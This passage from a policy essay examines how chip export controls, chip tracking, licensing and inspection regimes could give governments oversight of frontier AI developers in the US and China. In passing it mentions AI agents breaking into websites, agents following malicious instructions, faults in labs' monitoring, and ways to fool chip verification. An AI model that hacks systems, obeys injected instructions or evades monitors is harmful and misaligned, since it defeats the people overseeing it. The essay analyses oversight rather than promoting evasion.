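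An International AI Agency would write the standards and monitor whether states met them, and the exporting states would enforce them through their own licensing laws. Belfield thinks the plan needs only a few active members, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He is less clear about who would make the final decision on a disputed case. He writes of regimes "certified" by the agency, but the exporters would have to withhold the chips, and an exporter might not want to lose a large customer.

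The rule would affect a company through its own government. Suppose a developer in Saudi Arabia wanted to train a frontier model. To keep the country's certificate, the Saudi government would have to make the developer report the planned run, assess its risks, secure the model's weights and let independent evaluators test it. If the developer refused, the government could stop it from accumulating chips. If the government tolerated the refusal, every company in the country could lose its supply of chips.

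Belfield expects critics to object that controls encourage smuggling and home-grown chips, that countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia may resent a system that divides the world into countries that supply chips and countries that must ask for them, and that China may see the plan as hostile. He answers the last objection by noting that existing controls already cut China off from advanced chips, while his agreement would let it regain access in return for verified assurances.

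Access to advanced chips was a stronger incentive for Chinese developers to accept oversight in 2024 than it is now. In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's stronger chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review licences for certain advanced chips. Reuters reported that an independent laboratory would test the chips, that buyers had to show adequate security and that sales to China could not exceed half of those to American customers. None of the reported conditions required buyers to let outsiders examine their AI models, so a Chinese developer has little reason to admit inspectors in exchange for these chips.

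The United States has also given up some of its leverage elsewhere. US rules still require a licence for sales of the most advanced chips worldwide, but the Commerce Department enforces this mainly for countries on its watch lists and for companies based in places such as China. Most other countries can buy the chips without a licence, so the department would have to resume enforcement before it could ask them for anything in return.

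### Smuggling and the seller's interest

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any. Nvidia sells to computer makers, which sell to data centres and cloud companies. Huang attributed the leak to "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

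Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a data-centre operator in Singapore. Nvidia's general counsel put the company on a no-sale list after it blocked some inspections of shipments. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* dates the ban to June 2025. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating. Whatever the investigation finds, the episode shows that a supplier can punish a customer for refusing inspection, though a sales ban stops only future deliveries.

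In 2024, Belfield cited assessments that chip smuggling was relatively small. A year later, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many chips in one place would have made a frontier cluster at the time, but smuggled chips usually go to many separate buyers, which makes them less useful for a single large training run.

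Nvidia has a financial reason not to investigate chip smuggling too closely. When Washington restricted its H20 chip in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. After the general counsel testified, Representative Brian Mast said Nvidia's controls were probably those of a video-game chip maker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Nvidia also gave $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project a couple of months before the administration allowed the H200 sales, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, though the timing doesn't show that the gift led to the decision.

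Huang promised the senators a chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls. These may help, but a government that wants to trade chips for oversight cannot leave enforcement to a company that profits from selling more chips.

### Finding a missing chip

Belfield would start with a registry that gives every advanced chip an identity number and records each owner. Inspectors could then visit data centres and check a random sample. If the registry listed a million chips and 20,000 were missing, checking 200 would have a 98 per cent chance of revealing that at least one was missing. If only 1,000 were missing, the chance would fall to 18 per cent. Random checks are therefore much better at catching a diversion large enough for frontier training than a small theft, though they depend on owners letting the inspectors in.

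A chip could report its own location. In the method Belfield considers best developed, a trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres, because the signal has to travel there and back. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but would have to extract its secret code to make it seem closer.

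Location checks don't reveal who is using a chip. Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that Chinese developers remotely use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would pass every location check. Cloud companies could check their customers, but Ansari notes that a customer turned away by one provider can spread the work over several others.

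The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for export-controlled chips. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip sales to China and other adversaries, much as it can block arms sales. Both bills have bipartisan support, but neither was law when Huang testified. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of successfully lobbying against new export limits in the previous year's defence bill.

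Tracking could also drive customers away. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features but published no evidence that the chip had any. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches and argued that hackers could exploit such features.

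Nvidia has since accepted some tracking. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built location software that customers could choose to install. Because installation is optional, the software will not catch customers who plan to smuggle. Huang testified a year later about Fleet Intelligence, a system meant to help detect and prevent diversion, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*.

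### How long a cut-off would hurt

A country that loses American chips can try to make its own. In June 2025 an American export official told Congress that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. According to Warren, Nvidia has sold nearly a million advanced chips to China. Huawei's chips are also weaker, but it can compensate by connecting more of them. One of its 2025 systems connected 384 chips to compete with a 72-chip Nvidia system. Analysts estimated that the Huawei system used about four times as much electricity, which a government with plenty of power stations might accept.

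Chips already delivered also keep working after a cut-off, but Belfield argues that nobody can usefully stockpile them, because each generation soon falls behind the next. If the rest of the world doubled its computing power every year, then within two years the excluded country's computing power relative to everyone else's would fall to a quarter of what it was, which would ruin a company trying to stay at the frontier.

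But the same chips become more useful as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, if a model takes 80,000 chips to train today, an equally good one could be trained on 10,000 of the same chips two years from now. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on only 2,048 of the reduced-speed chips that Nvidia had made for China. But DeepSeek's founder had said earlier that year that the company's main problem was a lack of advanced chips, not money.

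The threat of a chip cut-off is therefore strong against a company that wants to lead the field, but much weaker against a government that wants one dangerous capability and can wait for it.

New hardware could make the threat last longer. Belfield describes chips that would slow down or stop unless they regularly received a signed permit, so a supplier could withdraw permission after delivery. Ansari cites estimates that such controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that enough of the new chips would come into use after another 4 years. If the work began in early 2027, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and 2035. They would amount to a kill switch, which Nvidia says its chips should never have.

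### American developers at home

Export controls affect American developers only abroad, so they don't stop OpenAI or Anthropic from filling a data centre in Texas with advanced chips. The July rule, for example, lets OpenAI and seven other American companies bring advanced chips into the UAE without a licence. Anthropic is not one of the eight, though it could apply.

Belfield proposes a domestic version of his bargain, in which only developers that submit to oversight could accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. In practice, large data centres would need a licence. The government could require their owners to report planned training runs, admit auditors and protect their models from theft, and could refuse them permission to expand if they did not comply.

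The United States once had a small part of such a system. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report clusters with fast connections between the chips and a capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s. It did not require them to ask permission for the clusters. Ansari thinks the order showed that officials can run such a reporting system, although nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company wanted to cheat. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

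Congress would probably have to pass a law to create a licence. The law would cover Google and Amazon even though they design their own chips, because it would apply to data centres and not to purchases from Nvidia. It would also bind every large American developer, so accepting auditors would put a company at little disadvantage to its domestic rivals. But officials could also limit what developers build by refusing a licence, so developers that welcome auditors might still fight the law. They could also try to avoid it by splitting a training run among several smaller sites, so the law would have to count all the chips that one company owns or rents.

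## Proposals for inspectors in American and Chinese laboratories

A licensing law for American data centres would not apply to a developer in China. An American company that fears its Chinese rivals would want them under the same rule, which would require an agreement between the two governments. As of December 2026, no treaty gives inspectors access to an AI developer in any country. The United States and China have a dialogue and have promised to warn each other of accidents.

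### What the two governments have agreed

The US and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced regular talks and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Beijing's version, also quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but calls the technology AI rather than SI. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would trigger it or what each side would disclose, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out.

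The channel could still create duties for companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a threshold for telling each other about them. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country would be a likely trigger. So far, most American requirements to report AI incidents are in state law, so those reports go to state officials.

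On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They could do so without letting each other test their models. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. A second dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have published any results from it by early December.

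Government AI institutes in other countries cooperate more closely. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. That November, nine countries and the EU formed a network of such institutes. Its first joint exercise used a Meta model that anyone could download. China was not a founding member. These institutes need a developer's cooperation to test a model unless its weights are public.

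### Three designs for inspection

| | An "IAEA for AI" | Certification of countries | Whole-laboratory inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters the company? | An international agency's staff | Only the company's own regulator | Inspectors from the rival country |
| What do they see? | The largest data centres and the AI systems trained there | Whatever national law allows; the international assessors see the regulator's work | Offices, data centres, code, messages and work logs |
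| What must the company hand over? | Chip inventories, computing records and access for audits | Reports and test results, to its own government | Read-only access to most internal records |
| What follows a refusal? | The agency tells governments, which decide what to do | The country may lose its certificate and some of its trade | The rival country may cut off chips or sabotage training |

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage says the first design needs access and credibility. Inspectors would check that no chips were missing and that nobody was taking model weights out on thumb drives. They would also audit AI systems against minimum safety and security standards. Like Belfield, he expects chips to be easier to track than nuclear material.

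A refusal would be harder to deal with. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a state to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. An AI agency built the same way could embarrass either country, but that country could veto any punishment. The two countries also disagree about the forum. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

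*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as the FAA rates aviation regulators, instead of sending foreigners into companies. If a French developer refused to let French officials test a model and France tolerated this, the organisation could withdraw France's certificate. Member countries would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains used French AI, and could stop exporting specialised chips to France.

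This is the easiest of the three designs for a company to accept, because the company's secrets stay with its own government. But the United States might fail the assessment, since no federal agency supervises its frontier developers. The import ban would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell which AI helped design a washing machine, and if AI helps make most products, a full ban on American or Chinese goods would badly hurt the countries imposing it. Withholding chips, as in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, is more practical.

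AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes the most intrusive design. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading laboratories, question employees and examine hardware. They could use AI agents to search the laboratories' records for violations. They could check the jobs that use the most computing power to enforce a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human supervision. They could also limit how long agents work alone and prevent agents from starting training runs.

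The precedent for these proposals is arms control, under which Americans and Russians counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. AI inspectors would have less direct evidence, because they would rely mostly on the company's own logs and monitoring. Outside evaluators found faults in such monitoring at both OpenAI and Anthropic, although neither company was trying to fool them.

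The plan's proposed response to a refusal is also dangerous. AI Frontiers suggests that a country denied access could tighten export controls, sabotage key chip suppliers or poison its rival's training data. Export controls are an ordinary form of pressure, but a government might well retaliate against sabotage or data poisoning.

### Do the secrets leak anyway?

Chinese inspectors in San Francisco would alarm American developers. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. A month later Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities.

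AI Frontiers replies that inspectors would make little difference, because employees change jobs, spies can bribe or coerce them, and hackers can break in. The invented figures in the opening section show how likely leaks must already be for this argument to hold. If a treaty bound every rival, the company would lose nothing by delaying, but it would still refuse if inspection raised the chance of a leak by more than 5.6 percentage points. If foreign inspectors were certain to take its secrets, it would accept only if it already put the chance of losing them above 94 per cent. A government could make the company accept a greater added risk by punishing refusal more heavily. Anthropic, though, plainly doesn't regard its secrets as lost. It now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make theft harder, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*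 (2026).

### Checking a claim without seeing the secret

Records of computing use give inspectors the least information. Inspectors can use them to find a large gap in the accounts, as the chip-hours example in the nuclear section showed, but a company could record a forbidden training run as computing used to serve customers.

Inspectors could catch that lie by having the company repeat part of the work. Yonadav Shavit described a version of this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During training, the company saves copies of the model at regular intervals and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, which is a short code calculated from the file. Nobody can rebuild the model from the code, but any later change to the file would change the code. The inspectors then choose some intervals at random, and the company retrains the model over those intervals on a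 computer both sides trust. If the results match the saved copies, the training record is probably genuine.

Suppose the record covers 10,000 intervals and the company has forged 200 of them. Inspectors who repeated 100 at random would have an 87 per cent chance of catching at least one forgery, and would use 1 per cent of the original computing power. However, chips doing the same calculation in parallel can give slightly different answers, so inspectors have to allow for small differences, and a cheat could try to hide forgeries within that allowance.

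Supervised rooms, where inspectors can read code but not copy it, need no new technology. They protect a model's weights well, because a trillion parameters stored at one byte each fill a terabyte, which nobody can memorise. They protect training ideas much less, because some fit in a sentence and an inspector skilled enough to judge a laboratory's research would remember the best of them.

Computation on private data could let inspectors test a model while keeping both the model and the test questions secret. The company and the inspectors first agree on a test program. The company then loads its model into a sealed machine, and the inspectors load questions that the company hasn't seen. The machine runs the test, releases only the score and erases the rest. A fingerprint of the model lets inspectors check later that the company is using the same one.

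Both sides would have to trust the machine. A machine built by the company might report a false score, and one built by the inspectors might copy the weights. A government could also attack the hardware. AI Frontiers mentions extracting secret keys from chips and using lasers to change individual bits. The trials so far have used only small models.

Two reports from 2025 show how much research remains. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The report concludes that governments could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI this way, but that many of the devices don't exist yet or have not faced a serious attack. *Verification for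 International AI Governance*, from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, also predicts that governments will need substantial preparation before they can rely on such checks.

Inspectors can use interviews, visits and reading rooms today, but these expose a company's ideas. The methods that would hide those ideas are not ready for frontier models. A limit on very large training runs is the easiest rule to start with, because inspectors could check much of it from chip counts and electricity use.

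### What Chinese developers already accept

Chinese companies are used to government testers. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones. The tests mostly cover political content, discrimination and other harmful or illegal answers, with little on loss of control.

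Officials also run tests themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials had reviewed models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI. An employee of a Hangzhou company said that a team from the regulator had worked in the company's conference room. The company failed at first, had to guess why, and needed months to pass.

Chinese developers have accepted outside testing and a limit on release from a regulator that can keep them out of their home market. But the 2023 rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they would not have covered a swarm of agents in an internal test.

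Foreign testers of Chinese models have mostly had to use published weights. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek models it had downloaded. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models. No leading Chinese developer appears to have given a foreign evaluator access comparable to METR's at Anthropic.

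The Chinese government might forbid American inspections even if Chinese developers agreed to them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. A government with that fear is unlikely to welcome American inspectors.

### What the companies and their advisers say

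The clearest corporate support for international inspection came from OpenAI. In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has also called for a monitoring body modelled on the IAEA. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Altman and Brockman's proposal for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", but by November 2026 OpenAI was much vaguer about who would enforce them.

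Amodei supports coordination with China on safety and welcomed the incident channel, but also wants Washington to maintain export controls. That position makes sense for an American company, but it would be hard to persuade Beijing to accept it. If both countries stopped at their present levels, China would be agreeing to stay behind, and it would probably ask for chips in return.

Few companies have said what they think of inspectors, and most open opposition has been to a slowdown. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagrees with Amodei and Altman that the industry needs to slow down, and notes that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his chips.

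In China, academics and government advisers have been more outspoken than companies. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports on a forum in Hong Kong after the American essays of 30 November. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered more than anything else. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, rejected a slowdown but suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. His proposal is fairly close to the certification of countries, and the reports would supply information for Triolo's incident channel. In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri similarly argued that the next talks should cover what developers must do before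 release.

### Would a deal between governments be enough?

A deal would still have to become law in both countries, and companies could weaken it during that process. In August 2025 investors and technology executives, including Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws, and Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Chinese rules can also become weaker between the draft and the final version. The 2023 draft on generative AI covered research and development, but the final version, published after a public consultation, exempted work that did not reach the public.

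Companies might also move. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, transferred its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. A frontier developer would find this harder because it needs an enormous data centre. In November 2026 Washington began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using those chips remotely. It exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, so an American developer could still train a model in those countries. A treaty would therefore have to cover a company's work both at home and abroad.

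Model weights published before an agreement takes effect would weaken it. Inspectors can't recall the copies, and people in countries outside the agreement can train them further. If the original run used 10²⁶ operations, further training with 1 per cent as much computation would use 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Inspectors watching only for huge runs would miss that training. An agreement could require tests before anyone published new weights, but that would burden Chinese developers most, because many of them publish theirs.

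Military work may be the largest gap. Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA noted that neither side put this in a written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither has explained how anyone would monitor it.

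Trager and colleagues limit their plan to civilian AI, although the same companies often do military work too. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If a company could close 10,000 chips in a 100,000-chip data centre to inspectors for classified projects, it could use them to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, at the chip speed assumed in the nuclear section.

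### What inspectors could not settle in Iran

Brundage favours an IAEA for AI, but he wrote about the limits of that model during the bombing of Iran. The nuclear inspectors had good access, and hardly anyone doubted their main findings. The United States and Israel still appeared to disagree about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and inspectors can't measure a decision the way they measure uranium. The inspectors also couldn't say what other countries should do if Iran believed that a bomb would make it safer.

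He expects similar trouble with AI. Inspectors could probably follow the ten largest data centres, but they would struggle with the top hundred and even more with the top thousand. They might also miss a company's decision to switch off an important safety feature because it was slowing down automated research.

Governments might also have very little time to respond to a breach. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments could negotiate if it broke the rules. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system could take hours or even seconds, although nobody knows yet. Twelve surprise visits a year, the most that inspectors make to a centrifuge hall, would have about a 3 per cent chance of catching a breach that lasted one day. Inspectors who stayed in the laboratory would do better, and Brundage suggests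 that trustworthy AI auditors might one day help them. Even if they reported a breach within the hour, Washington and Beijing would still need time to decide how to respond.
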